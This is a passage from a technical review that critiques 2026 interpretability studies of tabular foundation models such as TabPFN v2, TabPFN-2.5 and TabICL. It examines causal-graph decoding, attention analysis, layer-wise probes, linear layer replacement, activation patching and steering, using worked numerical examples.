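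Two of the comparisons have further problems. When the decoder reads the pre-trained activations, the data have passed through eight trained layers, four in TabPFN and four in the decoder. When it reads the tokens before TabPFN's layers, the data pass through only the decoder's four, so an eight-layer decoder would have been a fairer comparison. The other comparison uses a network fine-tuned to classify badly, which may damage all kinds of information. If a decoder trained to output plain correlations lost as much accuracy on that network, the loss would not be specific to causal information.

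Swelam and colleagues themselves found that the design of the decoder mattered about as much as the input. They tried three versions:

- Without a decoder, the learned vectors entered TabPFN as if they were query rows and used its frozen attention. This version scored lowest.
- In an "evolving" version, each decoder layer read the corresponding TabPFN layer.
- In the standard version, every decoder layer read TabPFN's fourth layer. This version scored highest.

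They infer that the causal information is complete after the fourth layer. But the weak result without a decoder suggests that the graph isn't stored in an easily readable form, although frozen attention trained for another purpose might miss even an explicit graph.

The finding that layers 4 to 6 work best is also uncertain. The decoder is designed to have as many layers as the part of TabPFN it reads, and the layer comparison seems to have changed the decoder's depth along with the layer being read. If so, a low score for the first layer could be due to the decoder having only one layer, and a low score for the last could be due to the difficulty of training a twelve-layer decoder.

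### Attention to direct causes

Researchers can look for causal structure in attention weights without a large decoder. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, measured how much attention TabPFN v2's answer token gives to each column. They reasoned that if the network has identified the direct causes of the target, those columns should receive the most attention.

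They generated 300 causal models with linear effects and another 300 with nonlinear ones. Each had 5 to 12 variables, and each table had 150 context rows and 50 query rows. At every layer, they ranked the columns by attention, averaged over the six heads, and calculated the AUROC for separating direct causes from other columns. These are the results for the linear models, with layers numbered from 0:

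| Layer | Regression | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.412 |
| 2–3 | 0.47–0.60 | 0.44–0.45 |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.645 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| 8 | 0.962 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.984 | 0.941 |
| 11 | 0.983 | 0.926 |

Li and colleagues call the jump at layer 4 a causal phase transition. For classification, the larger jump comes at layer 5. For regression, layer 1 already separates causes from other columns, but the causes tend to get less attention. Its AUROC is 0.185, so ranking the columns from least to most attention would score 0.815. The nonlinear models produced a similar pattern.

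By layer 11, a direct cause received an average attention weight of 0.276. Indirect causes, which affect the target only through other columns, received 0.076, the same as columns that were not causes. Li and colleagues conclude that the answer token has learned an approximate Markov boundary. A Markov boundary is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the target. It consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

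In all of these tables, however, the target came last in the causal order. It had no effects on the other columns, so its direct causes were the only columns needed to predict it. In the three-variable example with risk as the target, blood pressure is both the direct cause and the best predictor, and age adds nothing once blood pressure is known. A network that simply finds useful columns would therefore produce the same attention pattern as one that finds causes.

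Li and colleagues didn't test a target in the middle of the chain, such as blood pressure, which would help distinguish the two explanations. The best linear prediction of blood pressure gives a weight of 0.49 to age, its cause, and 0.35 to risk, its effect. The answer token should therefore attend to both columns if attention tracks useful predictors, but attend little to risk if attention tracks causes.

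They also do not compare their scores with a simple baseline such as linear regression, which would probably do very well on the linear tables. The true coefficients of direct causes were between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and the noise had a variance of 1. If a column directly affects one other input column with strength w, the standard error of its estimated coefficient is about √((1 + w²)/n), which is 0.18 when w = 2 and n = 150. Columns with several strong effects have larger errors, but ranking columns by the size of their coefficients would still usually put the direct causes first. Regression does not need information about causal direction to do this, because the target comes last in the causal order.

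Li and colleagues also report that positive and negative causes receive almost equal attention (0.282 and 0.272 at layer 11), and they infer that the model encodes the strength of an effect but not its sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so they are poorly suited to encoding a sign, but the value vectors that attention averages could encode it. The link with strength is also modest, since attention has a correlation of at most 0.284 with the coefficient. They describe this as a correlation with the signed coefficient, which is hard to reconcile with equal attention to both signs because a symmetrical V-shaped relation has a correlation near 0.

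A complete causal graph also includes arrows between the input columns, but the evidence that these can be decoded is much weaker. The average head's attention from one column to another identified these arrows only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. A logistic regression on all six heads reached AUROCs of 0.683 for classification and 0.654 for regression at layer 0, and 0.602 and 0.645 at layer 11.

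TabPFN v2 computes the attention weights at layer 0 before any token has received information from another row, so the scores at that layer can't reflect a relation that the model has estimated from the table. Any signal in those weights must come from the values within single rows, perhaps combined when the researchers pooled the weights over rows. The scores don't rise in later layers, so the attention weights show no sign that the network gradually builds a graph of the columns. Li and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network for either kind of attention.

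### Steering attention with a known graph

Li and colleagues then changed the attention weights, which tests whether they matter for the prediction. Before TabPFN v2 converts a score sⱼ for column j into an attention weight, they add a constant γ to the scores of chosen columns:

weight on j ∝ exp(sⱼ + γmⱼ),

where mⱼ is 1 for the chosen columns and 0 for the rest. With γ = 2, the boost multiplies a column's share relative to the others by e² ≈ 7.4. If five columns each have a weight of 0.20, boosting one of them raises its weight to 7.4/11.4 = 0.65. The chosen columns are the target's causes, including indirect ones, or its Markov boundary, and they come from a graph that the researchers supply.

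The main test used 144 synthetic causal models. Li and colleagues trained on ordinary data, then intervened in the test rows on a variable that doesn't cause the target, which broke misleading correlations. They chose γ without using the test labels. Steering towards the causes raised AUROC by 0.029 on average when the data for choosing γ contained the same kind of shift as the test, and by 0.011 when the shifts differed. Both gains were statistically significant, but when the shifts differed, steering improved the result for only 44% of the models. In 40% of runs, the selection procedure resulted in no steering.

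Li and colleagues also used measurements of 11 proteins whose causal graph is known. After a chemical intervention, TabPFN's AUROC for one protein fell from 0.689 to 0.459. Steering raised it by 0.092, to 0.551, while steering with a random graph raised it by 0.013. They chose γ on the test data, so the gains are upper bounds. Their negative control, a protein with no known causes among the columns, showed exactly zero gain, but this was guaranteed because the attention weights don't change when there are no columns to boost.

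Steering barely improved predictions on patient data. Of five outcomes, only length of stay after surgery showed a significant gain, with R² rising from 0.656 to 0.685 at γ = 2. When Li and colleagues chose γ using only the training data, the gain shrank to 0.009 and was no longer significant. For the three yes-or-no outcomes, steering towards the supposed causes did no better than steering towards random columns. Li and colleagues attribute the null results to small cohorts and the lack of a suitable shift between training and test patients. Most of the available columns also counted as causes, and boosting nearly every column leaves the relative weights almost unchanged.

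These experiments show that attention from the answer token affects TabPFN v2's predictions. They don't show that the network has a causal graph of its own, since the graph comes from outside the network and the intervention works like a soft form of column selection. If anything, the gains on synthetic data suggest that TabPFN doesn't already rely on causes alone, because a network that did would gain little from extra attention to them when other correlations break down.

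Boosting attention between columns that the graph connects did not improve performance when γ was fixed at 2. On the patient data, it reduced R² for length of stay after surgery by 0.237.

The benefit also did not carry over to TabPFN-2.5. On 72 synthetic runs with γ = 2, steering the answer token towards causes raised AUROC by 0.021 in TabPFN v2 and by 0.003 in TabPFN-2.5. Li and colleagues tried seven ranges of layers in TabPFN-2.5, and the best gave a gain of 0.004. Neutralising the model's thinking rows didn't restore the effect.

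### What a network trained to output graphs can tell us

TabPFN-CFM, which is similar in design to TabPFN, outputs causal graphs accurately. With 1,024 rows, its AUROC for direct arrows was 0.902 on tables from its own generator and 0.889 on tables with unfamiliar functions. Zhu and colleagues trained it from scratch, with a loss that penalised errors in the graph as well as in the predictions. Its accuracy shows that a network of this type can represent causal graphs when trained to do so, but not that TabPFN v2 does, because TabPFN v2 was trained without a loss on the graph.

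TabPFN-CFM's readout could still improve on the experiment by Swelam and colleagues. It first averages each column's final activations over all context rows, then calculates the arrows from these averages with a few matrices. At TabPFN v2's width of 192, such a readout would have roughly 110,000 weights instead of 3.6 million. It also couldn't compare individual rows, so it would have to rely on relations that the frozen network had already computed. If it recovered the graph from TabPFN v2's activations, but did much worse when TabPFN's weights were randomized, that would be far stronger evidence that TabPFN itself had inferred the graph.

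## At which layer the prediction can be read

TabPFN v2 must encode its own prediction, at the latest in its last layer, whether or not it encodes coefficients, diagnoses or causal graphs. Researchers can therefore look for the layer at which the prediction becomes readable without first guessing what else the network represents. Two 2026 studies of TabPFN v2 reached very different answers. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found enough information for a reliable prediction in the early layers, while Biloš and colleagues found that a probe did no better than chance until layer 9, the tenth of twelve.

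### A decoder for every layer

Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied six models: the first TabPFN, TabPFN v2, TabPFN-2.5, TabICL, and two sizes of LimiX, which keeps separate tokens for columns as TabPFN v2 does. They used 49 binary classification tasks, 15 from the TabArena benchmark (up to 10,000 rows and 100 columns) and 34 from PMLBmini (up to 500 rows).

In their most informative experiment, Rezaei Balef and colleagues gave each layer its own copy of the decoder, the network's output stage, and trained the copies further on synthetic tables with the rest of the network frozen. The logit lens, by contrast, applies the original decoder to every layer. All six models predicted well from early layers with the per-layer decoders, whereas good predictions appeared later with the original decoder. In TabPFN v2 and TabPFN-2.5, predictions from the original decoder kept improving across layers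 after those from the per-layer decoders had levelled off, which suggests that some later layers convert an existing prediction into the form the original decoder needs. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar gap, between layers 5 and 8, on arithmetic tasks.

Like the logit lens, the per-layer decoders aren't trained on the table being tested, so they can't learn from its labels which columns matter. If a decoder predicts well at some layer, the network must have used the labels of the context rows by that layer.

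The last layers also adjust the probabilities. With the original decoder, AUROC reached its final level several layers before balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies within each class) did. This can happen because AUROC depends only on ranking. If a model gives every sick patient a probability of 0.4 and every healthy patient 0.3, its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it classifies everyone as healthy.

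The other experiments on the trained models had these main results:

| Experiment | Main result |
|---|---|
| Compare activations between layers | Neighbouring layers are similar; in four of the six models, the layers form clear blocks |
| Subtract the average distance within classes from the distance between classes | The gap generally grows with depth, with a noticeable jump at layer 5 in TabPFN v2 |
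| Train a probe at one layer and test it at another | Probes transfer better to later layers than to earlier ones |
| Skip, repeat or swap layers | Skipping an early layer does the most damage; repeating a layer helps slightly in two models; swapping usually hurts, especially in TabPFN v2 |
| Skip a layer and read the prediction at every later layer | Performance drops and then recovers, except after the loss of the first layer |

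Rezaei Balef and colleagues conclude that the layers refine a prediction step by step and that their computations overlap. The weakest evidence for this is the similarity between layers, because similarity doesn't reliably indicate which layers a model can do without. Cannistraci and Vogt found that TabICL's last block produces activations unlike those of any other block, yet a linear map can replace it completely.

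### A probe that works only from layer 9

Biloš and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer of TabPFN v2 to predict the class, using 49 classification datasets. For TabICLv2, they report layer-by-layer results for a different method, which takes a vote among the five context rows with the most similar activations.

| Layer (from 0) | TabPFN v2, linear probe | TabICLv2, five nearest rows |
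|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.307 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 0.287 | 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.522 | 0.835 |
| 8 | 0.467 | 0.847 |
| 9 | 0.780 | 0.849 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.855 |
| 11 | 0.602 | 0.856 |
| Model's own prediction | 0.854 | 0.864 |

Biloš and colleagues conclude that class structure becomes readable late in TabPFN v2, at a single layer, but is readable throughout TabICLv2. In TabICLv2, a linear probe already reaches an accuracy of 0.812 before the layers that compare rows, while always guessing the most common class gives an average of about 0.50. The row-comparing layers hold about 95% of the model's parameters, and Biloš and colleagues argue that a much lighter design could do most of what these layers do.

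Much of the prediction that can be read early in TabICLv2 can already be read from the raw columns. A vote among the five nearest context rows, using distances on those columns, reaches 0.772. TabICLv2's early stages and first row-comparing layer raise this to 0.824, and the remaining eleven layers raise it to 0.856.

TabICLv2's prediction can also appear to form late. *Thinking in Depth* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained one linear readout on the last layer, applied it unchanged to every earlier layer, and measured how strongly it favoured the true class on 38 datasets. In TabICLv2, 84.4% of the total movement in this measure came in the last third of the layers, compared with 51.5% in TabPFN-3. Readouts fitted separately to each layer find class information early, but that information takes its final form in the late layers.

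### How the same activations can give both answers

The disagreement over TabPFN v2 probably arises because the two studies trained their probes on different rows. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained only on query rows, because the activations of context rows inherently contain label information. To do this, they moved half of the labelled rows into the query set, so the network processed those rows without their labels. Biloš and colleagues trained on context rows and tested on query rows.

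Suppose, for example, that each row's activation has two numbers. The first is the patient's label, which is 1 for sick, 0 for healthy, or a placeholder if the label is unknown. The second is the network's estimate of the patient's risk.

| Row | Label or placeholder | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Context, sick | 1 | 0.9 |
| Context, sick | 1 | 0.6 |
| Context, healthy | 0 | 0.4 |
| Context, healthy | 0 | 0.2 |
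| Context, healthy | 0 | 0.1 |
| Query, actually sick | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Query, actually healthy | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The placeholder is the average of the five known labels, 0.4. A linear probe trained on the context rows can fit them perfectly by copying the first number and ignoring the second. It then outputs 0.4 for both query rows and classifies both patients as healthy. A probe trained on other query rows can't use the first number, because it is always 0.4. It has to learn to use the second, and it classifies both patients correctly, so the activations do contain a good prediction.

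Now suppose a later layer writes the prediction into the first number, so that the two query rows hold 0.9 and 0.1 there. The probe trained on context rows then gets both right. Its accuracy jumps at the layer where the prediction takes the same form as a known label, although the network had the prediction earlier. TabPFN v2 could plausibly make this change at layer 9, where its attention behaves like a vote over the context labels.

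Two of the scores from Biloš and colleagues support this explanation. First, the early probes do worse than always guessing the most common class, with a score of 0.287 at layer 2 compared with about 0.50. A probe that finds no signal should usually predict the most common class, so a score this low suggests that the pattern it learned on context rows gives wrong predictions on query rows. Second, the linear probe reaches only 0.602 at the last layer, while the model's own decoder reaches 0.854 from the same layer. The decoder's nonlinearity doesn't seem to be the main reason for this gap, because when Biloš and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on the final activations of the context rows, it beat a linear one by only 1.6 points.

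An appendix describes the procedure differently, with the probe tested on held-out context rows. The low scores at early layers fit the main description better, because context rows contain their own labels and should be easy to classify.

The difference in scores may add to the disagreement, since Biloš and colleagues report accuracy and Rezaei Balef and colleagues report AUROC. If the probe in the example gave weights of 0.95 to the first number and 0.05 to the second, it would output 0.42 for the sick query patient and 0.395 for the healthy one. Its AUROC would be 1 because the sick patient gets the higher output, but its accuracy would be only 50% because both outputs fall below the usual cutoff of 0.5. Training both kinds of probe on the same activations and scoring them in the same way would show how much each difference contributes to the disagreement.

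### When information survives in the wrong form

A network can also keep information in a form that its later layers can't use. Biloš and colleagues tested for this by disabling one block at a time and comparing two probes. They trained one probe on the intact network and then froze it, and they trained the other from scratch on the altered activations. Suppose the intact network stores its prediction e as (e, 0), and the damaged network stores it as (0, e). A frozen probe that reads the first number fails, while a retrained probe learns to read the second. The later layers can't use the new form either, because their weights, like the frozen probe's, were fitted to the original one.

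The clearest case is the block in TabICLv2 that condenses the column information for each row. Disabling it lowered the model's accuracy from 0.864 to 0.583. Before the row-comparing layers, the frozen probe fell from 0.812 to 0.555, but the retrained probe still reached 0.752. Class information had therefore survived, but the rest of the network used it poorly. However, 0.752 is slightly below the 0.772 that nearest neighbours achieve on the raw columns, so the surviving information may be little more than the class information already present in the table.

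Biloš and colleagues draw the same conclusion about block 0 of TabPFN v2, which they think sets up the coordinate system for later layers. When they removed the block's feed-forward step, the frozen probe's score at layer 9 fell from 0.780 to 0.404. They report that a retrained probe still recovered labels above chance, but in their test on 11 datasets it lost 48.1 points from a baseline of 0.907, so retraining recovered little of what the removal had destroyed. Block 9 is a better example, because disabling it lowered the frozen probe's score from 0.780 to 0.451, while the retrained probe lost only 6.3 points on the 11 datasets. Class information evidently reaches layer 9 without that step, which mainly changes the form of that information.

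The retrained probe also lost about 20 points when block 5 or block 6 was disabled. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that the distance between classes jumps at layer 5, and Li and colleagues found that attention to direct causes rises sharply at layer 4 or 5. The papers' layer numbers may differ by one, but together these results suggest that TabPFN v2 does important computation for the prediction well before layer 9.

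Frozen probes could also explain the recovery that Rezaei Balef and colleagues call self-repair. They trained a decoder for each layer on the intact network and kept it fixed when they removed a layer. If the decoders perform worse straight after the missing layer, the network may have lost part of its prediction, or the prediction may only be in a form the decoders weren't trained on. Retraining the decoders on the altered network would distinguish between these possibilities.

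### Replacing layers with a linear map

In an abstract for ICML 2026, Cannistraci and Vogt reported that a linear map could replace up to about 94% of a model's blocks. The full paper of October 2026 raises the figure to 96% and covers eight models and 171 datasets. For each dataset, they run the full network once and then use regression, without labels, to fit a map from the activations entering the replaced blocks to those leaving them.

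Replacing half the blocks lowered the median AUROC by at most 0.002 in every model. With only one block left, TabPFN-3 performed nearly as well as the full model, but TabPFN v2 lost 0.101 on average. When Cannistraci and Vogt removed the same blocks without inserting a map, most models fell to chance performance. The skipped layers had therefore been changing the activations in ways the rest of the network depended on.

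A successful linear replacement does not show that the skipped layers computed something simple. Suppose a layer multiplies a query row's value x by a slope β that the network has estimated from the context rows. Across tables, both β and x vary, so no single linear map can compute their product. Within one table, β is constant, so a linear map that multiplies x by that constant reproduces the layer exactly. A map fitted to one table can therefore include the result of a computation that the full network had to perform. Cannistraci and Vogt's transfer tests fit this account. A map for half of TabICL's depth worked almost as well on a second intensive-care dataset as on the one used to fit it, but maps transferred less well between datasets with different columns.

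Averaging scores across datasets also obscures the ones that need depth. For the six models that, like TabPFN-3, use one token per row in these layers, the largest average loss with one block left was 0.128, on the monks-2 dataset, where the label follows a logical rule over the columns. Interpretability researchers often choose tasks with exact rules, so their experiments may need the depth that goes unused on ordinary benchmarks.

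Gong and colleagues found similar variation between individual rows in TabPFN-3. In 72.2% of cases, the predicted class did not change after layer 9 of 24, although the activations did. Ambiguous rows, which had close neighbours from another class, gained most from later layers.

### Does one layer do the same job again and again?

If the layers repeat one kind of refinement, a single layer used several times might be enough. Rezaei Balef and colleagues tested this by training three versions of nanoTabPFN, a small model similar to TabPFN v2. One had six layers, one had a single layer, and one passed its activations through a single layer up to six times. The looped version performed almost identically to the six-layer version with 20% of the parameters (750,154 compared with 3,717,514). The single layer without a loop did clearly worse. Looping did not reduce computation, since training took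 68.8 hours for the looped version and 62.3 for the six-layer one.

Gong and colleagues took one block from the trained TabPFN-3 model and applied it repeatedly in place of the original sequence, which reduced accuracy on average. Running the original blocks in a shuffled or reversed order also hurt performance on most tasks. These findings are compatible with the looped nanoTabPFN result because nanoTabPFN was trained to apply one layer repeatedly, whereas TabPFN-3's blocks were trained to run in a fixed order. The looped model shows that good predictions don't require a different operation at each layer, but not that the layers of an existing model all perform the same operation.

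### What it means to say that a layer computes something

When a network refines an estimate over several layers, it is hard to assign the computation to one of them. Suppose the true slope is 0.5, the network's estimate starts at 0, and each of four layers halves the remaining error. The estimates after each layer are 0.25, 0.375, 0.438 and 0.469. The layer at which the slope counts as "computed" then depends on the threshold, since the estimate first passes 70% of the true value at the second layer and 90% at the fourth. Ablation doesn't single out a layer either, because skipping any one of them gives the same final estimate of 0.438.

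The same network would appear to repair itself if its second layer were removed. The estimate at that point would be 0.125 too low, but the later layers would shrink the gap to 0.031 just by doing what they normally do. Small ablation effects can therefore mislead even in a network without backup components, so researchers also need to remove groups of neighbouring layers.

A large effect is also ambiguous, because how important a block appears depends on which other blocks remain. When Cannistraci and Vogt replaced single blocks of TabPFN v2 with a linear map, only block 0 was critical. But when they kept just one block, AUROC fell by 0.281 if it was block 0 and by only 0.071 if it was the last block. The last block produces activations that the decoder can use, and a linear map does this poorly.

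The product a·b becomes decodable at layer 6, but that doesn't establish that layer 6 computes it. Layer 6 might make a product already computed by layer 5 easier to decode, or it might complete an estimate that several layers have improved. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by training a probe for a·b at each layer on many other tables, then removing layers 5 to 7, one at a time and together, and retraining the probes after each removal.

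## Attention heads and steering in TabPFN-2.5

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (June 2026), Gupta, Mandal, Deshpande and Kumar intervened on parts of a layer instead of whole layers. They studied the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers. In each layer, the attention step that mixes the tokens within a row has three heads, giving 54 heads to test. They conclude that one head matters two to five times as much as the others at its peak layer, and that the peak layer changes with the task. They also tried to steer the model and failed, which they attribute to the way it learns from context.

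The TabPFN-2.5 study is presented as the first causal mechanistic analysis of a tabular foundation model. Aßmann makes the same claim for experiments on ConTextTab in *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects*. Biloš and colleagues had published interventions on TabPFN v2 a month earlier.

### The two tasks

In the first task, the label is y = a·b + c. In the second, called Pairwise-50, the table has 50 columns and the label is the sum of all products xᵢxⱼ, which makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 products. This sounds much harder than one multiplication, but the label also equals

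y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀)².

With three columns holding 1, 2 and 3, the nine products add up to 36, which is (1 + 2 + 3)². The model therefore needs only a sum and a square. Attention is well suited to the sum because it averages vectors, and a feed-forward network can approximate the square. Pairwise-50 has more columns than the first task, but it doesn't obviously need more steps.

Activation patching, which copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, also requires a way to corrupt the input. For the main results, Gupta, Mandal and colleagues shifted b in the first task and added 3 to each of ten columns in the second. The second shift may have pushed the rows far outside anything in the context. If the columns are independent standard normal variables, their sum has a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.1, and the shift raises it by 30. The true label then rises by 900 on average,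 or nearly 13 of its standard deviations. If the reported change in the prediction, 1.81, is also in standard deviations, the prediction moved only about a seventh as far as the true label, so the experiment traced how the model handles inputs it can't extrapolate to.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the results of patching depend on how the input is corrupted. When they corrupted the subject of a factual prompt with random noise, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak was much weaker when they swapped in another real subject. They recommend corruptions that produce ordinary inputs.

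Gupta, Mandal and colleagues also tried replacing 25 of the 50 columns with random values. Individual predictions moved up or down, but these changes mostly cancelled out in the average, leaving a gap of about 0.05 between the clean and corrupted runs. With a gap that small, a change of 0.02 counts as 40% recovery. The apparent peaks in recovery also moved with the random seed, and the researchers set these results aside. Calculating recovery separately for each row, using only rows with a large gap, would have avoided the cancellation.

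### One head or two?

The table shows the main results, with heads and layers numbered from 0. Ablation effects are in standard deviations, σ.

| | y = a·b + c | Pairwise-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per row | 4 | 35 |
| Largest ablation effect | Head 2, layer 0: 0.076σ | Head 2, layer 16: 0.074σ |
| Attention entropy at layer 0 | Head 0: 0.22; Head 2: 0.22 | Head 0: 0.22; Head 2: 0.24 |
| Best recovery from one column token | over 100%, layers 0–4 | near zero in every layer |

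The study presents Head 2 as a single dominant head whose most important layer depends on the task. However, Head 2 in layer 0 and Head 2 in layer 16 are different components that have different weights and share only a number. Swapping Heads 0 and 2 in layer 16, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, would leave the model's function unchanged. Since training starts with no difference in kind between the three heads, the most important heads in two different layers have a one-in-three chance of sharing a number.

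The effects are also small. If removing the head moves each prediction by 0.076σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the labels, and the direction of each shift is unrelated to the prediction's existing error, the mean squared error rises by (0.076σ)² ≈ 0.0058σ². R² then falls by about 0.006, for example from 0.990 to 0.984. Biloš and colleagues produced much larger effects in TabPFN v2. Forcing the cross-row attention in layer 9 to weight all context rows equally reduced the average regression score from 0.789 to 0.585, and disabling the feed-forward step in a block reduced it to −0.010. They altered whole steps rather than single heads, so the comparison is rough.

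These small effects may understate what the heads do, given the redundancy across layers that Rezaei Balef and colleagues found. Removing heads in pairs and larger groups would test this.

The main results come from one random seed, and the top-ranked head has the largest of 54 measured effects, so it could rank first by chance. Repeating the experiment on 20 newly generated tables for each formula would show whether the same head consistently ranks first. The two tasks also can't establish that the important layer depends on complexity, because they differ in the number of columns and tokens, the formula and the distribution of the labels. A series of tasks with the same columns, such as a + b + c, a·b + c and (a + b + c)², would be a better comparison.

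The heads' patching effects peaked at different layers from their ablation effects. The two can differ because ablation removes everything a head contributes, while patching restores only what differs between the clean and corrupted runs. For example, a head that helps format the activations for every task could have a large ablation effect and a negligible patching effect.

### What is in the token for c?

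Gupta, Mandal and colleagues also patched and ablated one token position at a time across all three heads. For y = a·b + c, they call the four tokens a, b, c and the label. Ablating the first token reduced the prediction from 4.117 to 2.591, and ablating the second reduced it to 2.508, but ablating the third reduced it only to 4.074. They conclude that c is dispensable because it is only added.

That can't be true of the task, because the label rises by 1 when c rises by 1, and a model that ignored c would make large errors. The preprocessing described in the study's appendix suggests another explanation. The software keeps the three original columns, adds a transformed copy of each, and appends a fingerprint of the row, which makes seven columns. It then groups the columns in threes, so the three tokens hold three, three and one, and can't correspond to a, b and c. If the columns stay in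 the order the software creates them in, the third token contains only the fingerprint, and the experiment showed that the model doesn't need the fingerprint.

Averaging could also hide the effect of c. If 4.117 is an average over many rows and c is positive as often as negative, removing c would change individual predictions but leave the average almost the same. Another weakness is that the percentages divide each change by the size of the prediction. Removing the first token lowered the prediction by 1.53, or 37%. If 100 were added to every label, the same change would be only about 1.5%.

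The patching results for single tokens are more plausible. In layers 0 to 4, restoring the second token recovered more than 100% of the gap, and restoring the answer token recovered almost nothing. By layer 13 the answer token mattered more, and at layer 17 restoring it recovered about 100%. Information about the corrupted input evidently moves into the answer token over the course of the network. It has to get there eventually, but these results show roughly which layers it happens in.

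### When 100% recovery is guaranteed

In another experiment, replacing the complete state of a layer recovered 100% of the gap at every layer, which the study presents as evidence of distributed representation. But as with the block patches by Biloš and colleagues, this score was certain in advance, because the later layers receive exactly the same input as in the clean run. An untrained network would also score 100%, as would a network that stored everything relevant in a single number.

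To find out how widely the information is distributed, an experimenter has to patch parts of the layer and compare the size of each patch with how much performance it recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda note, for example, that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components is more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. They also point out that an activation copied from layer N already reflects clean versions of everything before it. A high score at a late layer can therefore mean that earlier layers did the relevant computation.

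The opposite result, almost no recovery, can be just as predictable. With one query row, patching that row recovered 100% of the gap, and patching any other row recovered none of it. With 64 query rows, no single row recovered much. Query rows don't exchange information, so each one mainly determines its own prediction. Restoring one of 64 rows should therefore close about 1/64 (1.6%) of the average gap, however simple the computation inside that row is. Gupta, Mandal and colleagues instead infer from the low recovery that the computation can't be localised by row when they average over many predictions.

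### How recovery can be negative

A negative recovery score means that restoring a head's clean activation moves the prediction further from the clean one. This doesn't necessarily make the head harmful.

One cause is that components partly cancel each other. Suppose the output is the sum of two heads, which contribute 5 and −1 in the clean run and 1 and 1 in the corrupted run, for totals of 4 and 2. Restoring the second head alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, a recovery of (0 − 2)/(4 − 2) = −100%. Restoring the first alone gives 6, a recovery of 200%. The second head normally offsets part of the first head's contribution, so restoring it while the first is still corrupted moves the output further from its clean value.

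Multiplication can produce negative scores without any correcting head. For example, if the output is a·b, with a = 2 and b = 2 in the clean run and a = 1 and b = −1 in the corrupted run, the outputs are 4 and −1. Restoring the clean a in the corrupted run gives 2 × (−1) = −2, a recovery of −20%, because the larger a amplifies the corrupted b. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that patching scores generally contain such interactions. They prove that the interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations and are negligible where the network behaves almost linearly. Large input shifts therefore make the scores of single heads harder to interpret.

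An unnatural corruption can also reverse the sign of a head's score. Zhang and Nanda describe a head in GPT-2 small that helps the model detect a repeated name. Its score was negative when they added noise to the name, but not when they replaced it with another name. They tentatively suggest that the noise had broken the head's normal behaviour.

Mixing clean and corrupted parts can create unnatural activations, even if both runs are ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce such departures, but they stress that many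 are harmless because they do not affect later layers. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that the frequency of harmful departures in practice is still disputed.

### Attention entropy

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one receiving token with attention weights p₁ to p_F, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ / ln F.

It is 0 if one token gets all the weight and 1 if all F tokens get the same weight. With four tokens, the value is 0.22 when one token gets about 94% of the weight and the other three share the rest.

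At layer 0, Heads 0 and 2 were about equally selective in both tasks, but removing Head 0 had almost no effect on the prediction, while removing Head 2 had the largest effect in the experiment. A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. Even a perfectly selective head can have little or no effect if its value vectors are close to zero or the output matrix maps them to zero.

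Gupta, Mandal and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their comparison supports only the claim that it is not sufficient. A head could add up 50 columns without being selective, by giving them all equal weight, and its entropy would then be 1. In the experiment by Biloš and colleagues, TabPFN v2's attention in layer 9 was already close to uniform on regression tasks, but making it completely uniform still did considerable damage.

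### What the important head carries

Even a large, reproducible effect would not show what Head 2 in layer 0 contributes to a·b + c. The head might help to multiply, copy b into other tokens, or prepare the activations for any task. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that removing an early layer generally does the most damage. Ablating the head on y = a + b + c, with the same columns, would show whether its role is specific to multiplication.

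Shifting b can't separate these explanations, because it changes b, the product and the prediction together. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing pairs of inputs that differ in one property at a time. For this formula, one could start with a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, where the label is 7, and copy in an activation from a row with a = 1 and b = 6, which has the same product. If the activation carries the product, the prediction should stay at 7. If it carries only b, later layers should multiply the old a by the new b and return 2 × 6 + 1 = 13. An activation from a row with a = 2 and b = 5 wouldn't separate the two hypotheses, because both predict 11.

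### Contrastive activation steering

Gupta, Mandal and colleagues also tested whether TabPFN-2.5 encodes multiplication as a fixed direction. They used contrastive activation steering, a method from language model research. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of inputs that differ in one concept, averages the difference between their activations, and adds the resulting vector to the activations in other runs. If the vector represents the concept, the output should shift towards that concept.

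They proceeded as follows:

1. They took rows with y = a·b + c and made a second version in which b was 0, so that y = c.
2. They recorded the activations of all four tokens at layer 0 and subtracted the average of the second set from that of the first. This gave a vector δ, calculated from 512 samples.
3. They added α·δ to the activations at layer 0, using 256 other samples to choose a strength α between 0 and 10.
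4. They measured the effect on a further 256 samples.

Steering had practically no effect. The mean squared error improved by 0.0%, and recovery was −0.8%. Random and shuffled vectors did no better. The steering direction was fairly stable, since vectors calculated from two separate sets of samples had a cosine similarity of 0.71 (1 would mean the same direction). But averaging over samples made the vector about 300 times shorter than the differences for individual samples.

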